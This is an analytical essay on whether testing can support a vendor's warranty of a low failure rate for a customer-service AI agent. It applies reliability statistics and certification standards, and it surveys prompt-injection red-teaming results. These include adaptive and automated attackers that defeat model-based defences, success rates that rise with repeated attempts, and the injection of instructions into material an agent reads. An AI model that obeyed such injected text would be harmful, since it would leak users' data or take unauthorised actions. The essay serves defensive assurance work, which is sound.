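Suppose 100 vendors each run 2,995 independent tests on their own agent. Ninety of the agents fail slightly more than 1 time in 1,000, and ten fail 1 time in 10,000. About 5% of the bad agents (four or five) and 74% of the good ones (about seven) will pass with no failures. So more than a third of the agents that "passed at 95% confidence" are worse than 1 in 1,000. The share is this high because most of the agents were bad to begin with, even though the test worked correctly.

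A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. The answer can then be stated directly as a probability, such as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Kaur shows how little a clean test can change such a belief. If one hypothesis is that a harm occurs 1 time in 1,000 and the other is that it occurs half as often, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, a small change. The same formula gives 0.08 for the vendor's 5,000 tests, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but 0.89 for the effective sample of 240.

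The prior is difficult to choose, and when a test finds no failures, it can largely determine the bound. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the Bayesian bound is almost identical to the classical one. But this prior implies a 50% chance that the agent fails in more than half of its conversations, which is implausible for a product on sale. A prior that concentrates on very low rates would make almost any test look reassuring.

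### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 80% confident that this agent fails at most 1 time in 10,000", rather than a complete prior. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. According to Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo then used it to estimate the chance that a system will not fail in its next uses.

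Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the least favourable prior for confidence in an upper limit. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to support a weaker limit p. After n independent clean tests, the confidence that the rate is within p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

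The same calculation can be applied to the vendor, with ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, assuming its tests are a fair sample of use. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence, perhaps because ordinary code outside the model checks every refund, ends with 99.7% after 5,000 independent clean tests. If the tests are so clustered that they are equivalent to only 240 independent ones, the assessor ends with 83%. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence reaches 91% with 5,000 independent tests but only 12% with 240. When the tests are heavily clustered, the first assessor's final confidence therefore comes almost entirely from the checks on refunds.

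In their example, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Good prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if the assessor can justify it.

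The method also applies when the product changes. Suppose the maker updates the car after it has driven those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs another 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The extra miles are necessary because the assessor has good reasons to trust the old version but only a vague belief that the new one is at least as good. A vendor faces much the same problem when its model supplier replaces the underlying model.

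Salako and Zhao dropped the assumption that tests are independent and found that a very long clean record can eventually lower confidence. As clean results accumulate, explanations other than reliability become more plausible, such as easy tests or a grader that misses failures. In some cases, a record with a few isolated failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, because it is evidence that the tests can detect failures. A long clean record doesn't lower confidence if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, but that is hard to justify for a language model. The vendor could respond by putting a few known failures among its tests and showing that the grader finds them.

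Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim. A prior that is conservative enough for "the rate is below 1 in 1,000" may be too optimistic for "the next 10,000 conversations will contain no failure". They showed in a later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), that even a cautious assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that count failures without giving their type. The vendor's logs should therefore distinguish leaked addresses from improper refunds.

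### Forecasting failures too rare to count

Estimating a failure rate by counting failures takes many tests when failures are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model produces no harmful output in a sample, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero, whether the model is perfectly safe or will fail after testing.

An attack that fails once might still work 1 time in 500. To learn more from each test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output. This can be estimated by running the query many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. Even if no test produces the harmful output, the estimates show which queries came closer to producing it.

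The forecast extrapolates from the tested queries most likely to cause a failure. It converts each query's failure probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line from 1,000 tested queries gives an estimate of the highest failure probability among 100,000.

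The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The method was also used to forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce a specified harmful answer. From 1,000 queries, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was off by a factor of about 300.

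An error of this size is tolerable when deciding whether a danger needs attention, but not in a warranty. If the vendor forecast 50 failures a year and was wrong by a factor of 20, the true number could be 1,000, the most its promise allows. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. This vendor's ten highest scores might all come from one or two of its 50 scenarios, in which case the line would describe those scenarios rather than attacks in general.

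Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems with a method that also relies on the shape of a curve. The method makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often the model would choose a wrong answer. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often fail the test for normality, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl report that the estimates can still be accurate, citing one of 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the 0.1% failure rate the vendor is promising. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so at best it could help with the vendor's accidental failures.

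## Checking the bound against attackers who adapt

The vendor's upper bound of 6 in 10,000 applies to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as its tests. Attackers instead look for whatever works and, once they find it, use it again.

Suppose that one wording in 10,000 always makes the agent reveal another customer's address and every other wording always fails. The average success rate over all wordings is 1 in 10,000, well below the bound, and a test of 5,000 random wordings would miss the working one about 61% of the time. The clean result and the bound would both be correct, but an attacker who found that wording would succeed every time, as would anyone they told. Even with the buyer's limit of 20 conversations a day per account, 50 accounts could produce 1,000 failures in one day, which is the whole year's allowance.

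More generally, if p(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the test estimates the average of p(a) over the testers' pool of attacks. A persistent attacker gets close to the maximum, and a low average is weak evidence that the maximum is low.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

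With p at the bound of 0.06%, an attacker has about an 11% chance of getting through at least once in 200 attempts and a 45% chance in 1,000. One account would need 50 days to make 1,000 attempts under the daily limit. If the variants of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so that the bound is 1.2%, the chance is 70% after 100 attempts.

Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark in which a single strong attack got past the model 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

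The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of the targets and succeed 9.4% of the time on the other half. The average is still 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on a target is only 31%, and it never exceeds 50% however many attempts are made. For a given average rate, such differences always lower the chance of at least one success. The 45% is therefore too high for an attacker who keeps trying at the same average rate and learns nothing.

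An attacker who learns pushes the figure the other way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks that ran for up to 500 rounds. The strongest of the defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A tester who stopped after 247 clean rounds would have calculated an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of a break in each round, and so of 30% over the next 30 rounds. The early rounds were poor evidence about the later ones because the attacker was using them to find out what would work.

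### Success rates in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives success rates for prompt injection at several limits on the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. The material might be an email or, for the customer-service agent, a note attached to an order.

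One test used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from entries to public competitions because they worked on several models. Each percentage is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
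| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1's result is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. That would still not support a promise that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts will succeed, because the 95% upper bound is 0.15% even if the runs were independent.

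The type of task also matters. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, but never when it only called tools. This is encouraging for the vendor, whose agent looks up orders and pays refunds through tools. However, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors did not attack, because attacks tailored to one model tend to work better against it. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the tailoring that a determined attacker would do.

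Anthropic's other tests come closer to that. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios it later attacked. For browser use, the attacks came from tests against an older model. The table shows results without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. "Attempts" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

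| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, attempts | Fable 5.1, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |

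The two coding tests used the same scenarios and number of attempts, but Gray Swan had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5's rate rose 34-fold. Opus 5 had done better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. A warranty based on the 2.68% rate would have been wrong as soon as somebody built the second attacker.

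The scenario columns again show that attempts are not independent. At 2.68% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break nearly every scenario, but the earlier attacker broke only 27 of 40. In the computer-use test, all five successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario.

Extra safeguards helped, though less than the rates per attempt suggest. With software that inspects tool results for injected instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. Against Fable 5.1, its success rate fell to 12.80%, and it broke 36 of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, a fuller set of safeguards stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, but if each of the 110 scenarios counts once, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.7%. No attacker had adapted to those safeguards either.

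Some of the responses Anthropic tested came from a different model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model answers instead. Claude Opus 4.8 answers if the classifier screens for cybersecurity risks, and Claude Opus 5 answers if it screens for biology risks. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including all those in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone is secure, because the classifier determines which requests reach it and may remove the most dangerous ones. Still, a warranty that specifies the model version has to list any fallback model too.

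Anthropic calls the stronger coding test a "highly permissive threat model". Real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is less reassuring for the vendor, since anyone with a customer account can practise on its agent, and the second depends on whether the buyer is monitoring for attacks.

Good results also go out of date. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 had failed in a constrained coding setting. On a system with a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. By September, attackers were breaking the newer Opus 5 in every coding scenario. The two coding tests may not be comparable, but a buyer who had relied on the February coding result would have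 had little warning. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Researchers who propose a defence have often tested it on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Participants in a competition of over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises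 an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all, so their 90% isn't a forecast of how often an angry customer would succeed. It does show that the rates near zero depended on attackers not reacting to the defence.

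Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks on a browser agent succeeded 15.9% of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4% of the time against one called DeAction. Adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1% against DeAction, so a buyer who chose SnapGuard on the fixed results would have picked the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

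Progent, a defence that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model, is one apparent exception. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack only 2.6%. But an adaptive attacker can always go back to the standard attacks, so a good one should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. Either this adaptive attack was weak or the difference was noise. Progent's developers had found rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with their own adaptive attacks, which is better evidence that the defence holds up, though two sets of attacks are still not many.

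OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning they pass almost perfectly, so the company trained a model to find new attacks. A saturated test can't distinguish a secure system from one with weaknesses the test doesn't cover.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built 100 new scenarios and an automated attacker that revised its attempts as it went. A capable enough version of this attacker could reliably trick even models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The Gemini models were tested with safeguards outside the model switched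 off. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a successful attack does not imply real damage.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that every model's resistance fell when the attacker was more capable. This is a problem for a year-long promise because attackers will switch to better models as soon as they come out, even if the buyer makes the vendor keep the warranted model version unchanged.

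### Testing whole campaigns

An adaptive test can still produce a bound if the vendor counts the right unit as a trial. If the vendor wants to promise that an attacker will not obtain an address within 200 attempts, one trial is a campaign of 200 attempts by an attacker who starts afresh. The vendor's 5,000 attempts would make up 25 campaigns. If all 25 failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed would be 11%. To lower the bound to 1%, the vendor would need 299 campaigns, all unsuccessful, or nearly 60,000 attempts.

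This is a much weaker number than 6 in 10,000, but the buyer can use it to estimate how many attackers will succeed. If 500 attackers a year each make 200 attempts, a rate of 11% means about 56 of them get through. The buyer can then ask how much damage each could do before someone locks the account.

The bound would still apply only to attackers no better than the vendor's testers. The two coding tests show how much this can matter, so a warranty based on campaigns should specify who or what carried them out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a certificate issued before deployment cannot bound what an attacker does once observation ends.

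### Guarantees against every small change

Another approach is to prove that no attack of a stated kind can work, instead of sampling attackers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed the best-known example, for image classifiers. At the time, researchers could make these classifiers fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

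Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Then the answer stays the same for any change to the original image smaller than

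R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33 and R is about 1.16, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all these values alters each by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. So the guarantee covers every change within the radius, but the radius is small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5.

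The probabilities p_A and p_B come from sampling, so the guarantee has a confidence level, like the vendor's bound. But here the defender generates the noise samples, and so knows that they are independent and come from the right distribution, without having to guess what attackers will try.

The method works poorly for language. Words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, and there is no obvious measure of how different two sentences are. Counting changed words doesn't solve this, because changing one word can change the right answer. An agent should respond differently to "refund my order" and "refund her order", so it would be wrong to guarantee that it treats them alike.

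A more basic problem is that a person attacking a chatbot has no original message to stay close to. An attacker who wants an image classifier to mislabel a photograph of a stop sign needs the photograph to keep looking like a stop sign to people, but someone who wants a chatbot to reveal a stranger's address can type anything. Even a true guarantee against every attack within three words of a known message would therefore be almost useless to the buyer.

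### Limiting what injected text can trigger

A more promising guarantee for agents concerns what they can do, whatever text they read. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model reads only the user's request, which the design treats as trustworthy, and writes a short program of the steps needed. It never sees emails, web pages or other outside text.
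2. The second model reads the outside text and extracts items from it, such as a date or an address. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and before every tool call it checks the call against written policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague the document mentioned in some meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without reading the notes. The text might still cause the second model to extract the wrong email address. The interpreter would check whether that address may receive the document. If the policy does not allow it, the interpreter would block the call or ask the user. If the interpreter works correctly, no wording of the injected text can add a tool call to the program or send data where the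 policies forbid it.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the policies, and users may stop reading approval requests if the agent sends too many.

Several kinds of harm fall outside the guarantee. Hidden text can still make a summary false, since a false summary involves no forbidden tool call. If a policy is too loose, the guarantee does not prevent the harmful actions it permits. Information may also leak indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes, and the paper does not rule out all such leaks.

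CaMeL leaves a larger gap for the vendor, because it protects a user from text that other people wrote, and the vendor's main attackers are users. If a customer asks directly for someone else's address, CaMeL treats the request as trusted.

The same principle still works if the vendor also treats the customer's messages as untrusted. Ordinary code could take the account number from the login, and the database could refuse to return any other account's records. Then, even if the model fell for every trick a customer tried, it could not read another customer's address. This is an old idea in computer security, and it doesn't require language models to become harder to fool.

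### Warranting a mechanism or a rate

A vendor that built such a check could promise that "the agent cannot retrieve records belonging to any account other than the one that is logged in". This promise about a mechanism has some clear advantages over a promised rate of 1 in 1,000. The buyer's engineers can inspect the code. One verified counterexample is a breach, so nobody has to grade a million conversations or agree on where each conversation ends. A surge of attacks doesn't affect whether the promise is true.

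Some test evidence suggests that controls outside the model resist attacks better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while filtering the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But if the attacks came in campaigns of 500 rounds, there were only 30 campaigns, and the upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed is still nearly 10%. Where the filter is ordinary code, an engineer can work out what it will block, which is a better reason to trust it than this test result.

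Safeguards that use another model to spot attacks don't provide this kind of assurance. Anthropic's software for inspecting tool results cut the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but at least one attempt still succeeded in every scenario. A vendor could warrant that such software is switched on, but the share of attacks it stops still depends on the attacker.

Many failures also have no mechanism to prevent them. Deciding whether to refund a customer who says a parcel arrived broken takes judgement, and no access rule can detect a lie. Code can limit refunds to $200 each and one per order, which caps the loss on each order but doesn't stop improper refunds. The vendor could therefore warrant a mechanism for disclosures and a failure rate for refunds. It would then need new tests of refunds, since much of its existing evidence may concern disclosures.

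A strict check on accounts would also make the agent less useful to the buyer. The agent could no longer tell a woman where her husband's parcel is, even if the company's staff would gladly tell her. The vendor could let customers name relatives who may see their orders, but every such exception adds code that could contain a mistake.

Mistakes of that kind are the main risk in warranting a mechanism. When a model occasionally fails, the failures are usually scattered, and the buyer may notice the first few in time to act. But if a software update accidentally disables the account check, every customer's records are exposed at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this in any year and it would expose 50,000 customers. The expected number is 500 a year, half of what the vendor's original promise allows, but all 50,000 would be exposed in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the others.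 An insurer would price these two promises very differently, and a buyer comparing them should consider the worst case as well as the average.

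## Comparing the claim with what certification bodies accept

A promise of 1 failure in 1,000 is modest by the standards of nuclear, aviation and security authorities. Even so, a nuclear or aviation regulator would probably not accept it on the basis of 5,000 tests without a failure alone, and several certification schemes avoid failure rates for software altogether.

### Rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are so strict that no feasible test could show that software meets them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the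 average wait to 114 years.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program and cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, reaching the flight computer's target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs cause fewer failures than early ones, so each takes longer to find and fixing it helps less.

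Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ hours of clean operation will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A failure-free record therefore gives even odds that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free, so an observer must see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. If we apply the same formula to the vendor's 5,000 tests, and assume they are independent and resemble conversations in use, there is a 50% chance that the next 5,000 conversations will be failure-free, but only a 0.5% chance that the next million will be.

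Strong prior evidence could help, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers usually have it. Suppose a company has used the same development method for eight products and all eight met their targets. For someone who initially knew nothing about the method, the probability that the next product will also succeed is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, far below the confidence that a flight computer needs. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

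These results don't rule out the vendor's promise. Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" only for rates below 1 failure in 10 million hours. The vendor's limit of 1,000 failures a year is about 1 every nine hours, well within the range Butler and Finelli called low reliability. They also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in testing, which fits a customer-service agent fairly well.

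The vendor can run enough tests, so the strength of its claim depends on their quality. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging which results are correct then limit confidence in the results. For the vendor, these are doubts about its 50 scenarios and automated grader.

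### Adding a second safeguard

The vendor might try to reach a lower rate by having another model check each reply. If 1 attack in 100 succeeds against the agent and the checker misses 1 bad reply in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the two fail independently. If the checker misses every bad reply the agent gives, the rate is still 1 in 100.

Aviation engineers hoped for a similar gain from having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli calculated that three versions, each run once a second and failing once in a million runs, would together fail about once in 100 million hours if their errors were independent. Without independence, the failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together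 far more often than independence would predict.

One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explained that a failure in one version is evidence of a difficult input, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the programmers never share a mistake. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for inputs that defeat both the agent and its checker.

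### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical band for failures. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the band applies to the chance that it fails when called upon. For a system in continuous use, it applies to the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

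*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands and the amount of failure-free operation that an annex to the standard gives for each band at 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
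| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The vendor's claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is the strictest rate in SIL 2, and its 5,000 tests exceed the 3,000 in the table. However, the annex is guidance rather than a requirement, and its numbers hold only under the same conditions as the rule of three.

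The comparison also depends on what counts as a demand. A reactor's emergency shutdown system faces a demand when the reactor overheats, and the agent faces one when somebody attacks it, so the SIL figure corresponds to an attack success rate rather than a failure rate per conversation. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will overheat from its design and history, but attackers choose how often to attack and can search for the one situation that the agent can't handle.

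Daniels and Tudor object to using these statistics for software at all. Their example is a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so its earlier successes don't show that the next run will succeed. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is poor evidence that one copy will run for a million hours.

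This objection is weaker for a language model than for an ordinary program, because a model that samples its words partly at random can have a real probability of failing on a given input. But the objection still applies to anything that builds up over time. If the agent remembers earlier conversations, 5,000 test conversations that each start without memory are little evidence about a customer's fiftieth conversation.

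Littlewood and Strigini reply to such objections that uncertainty remains even if nobody puts a number on it. In 2011 they also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL showed about a system's actual reliability.

### What a nuclear regulator accepts

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that the best claim that can currently be justified for a single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Without a robust justification, inspectors should generally give such a system credit for no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands.

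To justify a figure better than 3 in 10, the operator of a nuclear site has to show that the developers followed good practice throughout, from the specification to the final tests, and that people independent of the suppliers examined the finished system thoroughly and found no significant faults. Finding many such faults casts doubt on the development process as well as the product.

ONR highly recommends statistical testing as part of this evidence. In its example, a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600, so the vendor has run enough. But ONR also expects the tests to be a random selection of real operating situations, in the proportions in which they occur. Every test should start with the system in the same state and configured as it is in use. The vendor can reset its agent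 before each conversation and fix its configuration, but it can't meet the random selection condition because its testers made up the 50 scenarios.

Even a perfect set of tests would be only supporting evidence. A claim of 1 in 1,000 is the limit for what ONR calls a class 2 system, and the case for that system's software should rest mainly on how people designed and checked it. ONR expects reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for analysis. Analysing it would help with the ordinary code around the vendor's agent but not much with the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can review line by line.

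ONR is also wary of multiplying failure probabilities across systems. Its inspectors should be suspicious when a little credit is claimed for each of several low-integrity systems, and should normally accept a combined failure probability no lower than about 1 in 10. By analogy, a vendor that stacked four AI filters would get little credit for the last three.

The Sizewell B power station combined two protection systems, with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, to support a claim that both would fail together only 1 time in 10 million. The justification relied on the second system being simple hardware, unlikely to share the first one's faults. The vendor's nearest equivalent to that second system is the account check, which runs in ordinary code.

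These numbers concern faults. ONR deals with cyberattacks separately, through measures such as restricting access and avoiding outside connections. An operator can't use its 46,000 failure-free tests as evidence that nobody will break in.

The regulator has no settled method for AI yet. In *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard considers current AI standards too immature to provide a solid basis for assessment and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It grades risk by the consequences of a failure and whether anyone would detect it, but not by how often failures occur, because this may be hard to determine for AI. It treats a plausible wrong answer as especially serious, since neither a monitor nor a person is likely to notice it. Many of the vendor's improper refunds would be failures of this kind.

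### Aviation's one in a billion

Advocates of numerical limits for AI often cite aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from an overall aim of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute one hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

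The target applies to the aircraft's systems. Engineers can calculate the hardware's contribution from the known failure rates of its parts, but they don't do the same for software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how serious its failure could be. Higher levels require more rigorous work, such as tracing every requirement to code and tests. As Daniels and Tudor point out, the standard states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

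Levy and Perl, who propose a statistical certificate for AI, treat the one-in-a-billion figure as proof that such thresholds are possible for complex systems. The figure is weaker support than they suggest, because nobody demonstrates that rate for the software. They also note that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. That record is impressive, but it doesn't cover software that correctly follows a wrong specification, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

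Littlewood and Strigini thought the aviation approach unsatisfactory because, in their view, authorities set a very low failure probability, found that nobody could prove it, and accepted other evidence that was also insufficient. The approach still has one advantage for a buyer, because the vendor can control whether it reviews every change to the agent's tools, and an auditor can check that it did. A contract could require these reviews alongside the failure rate.

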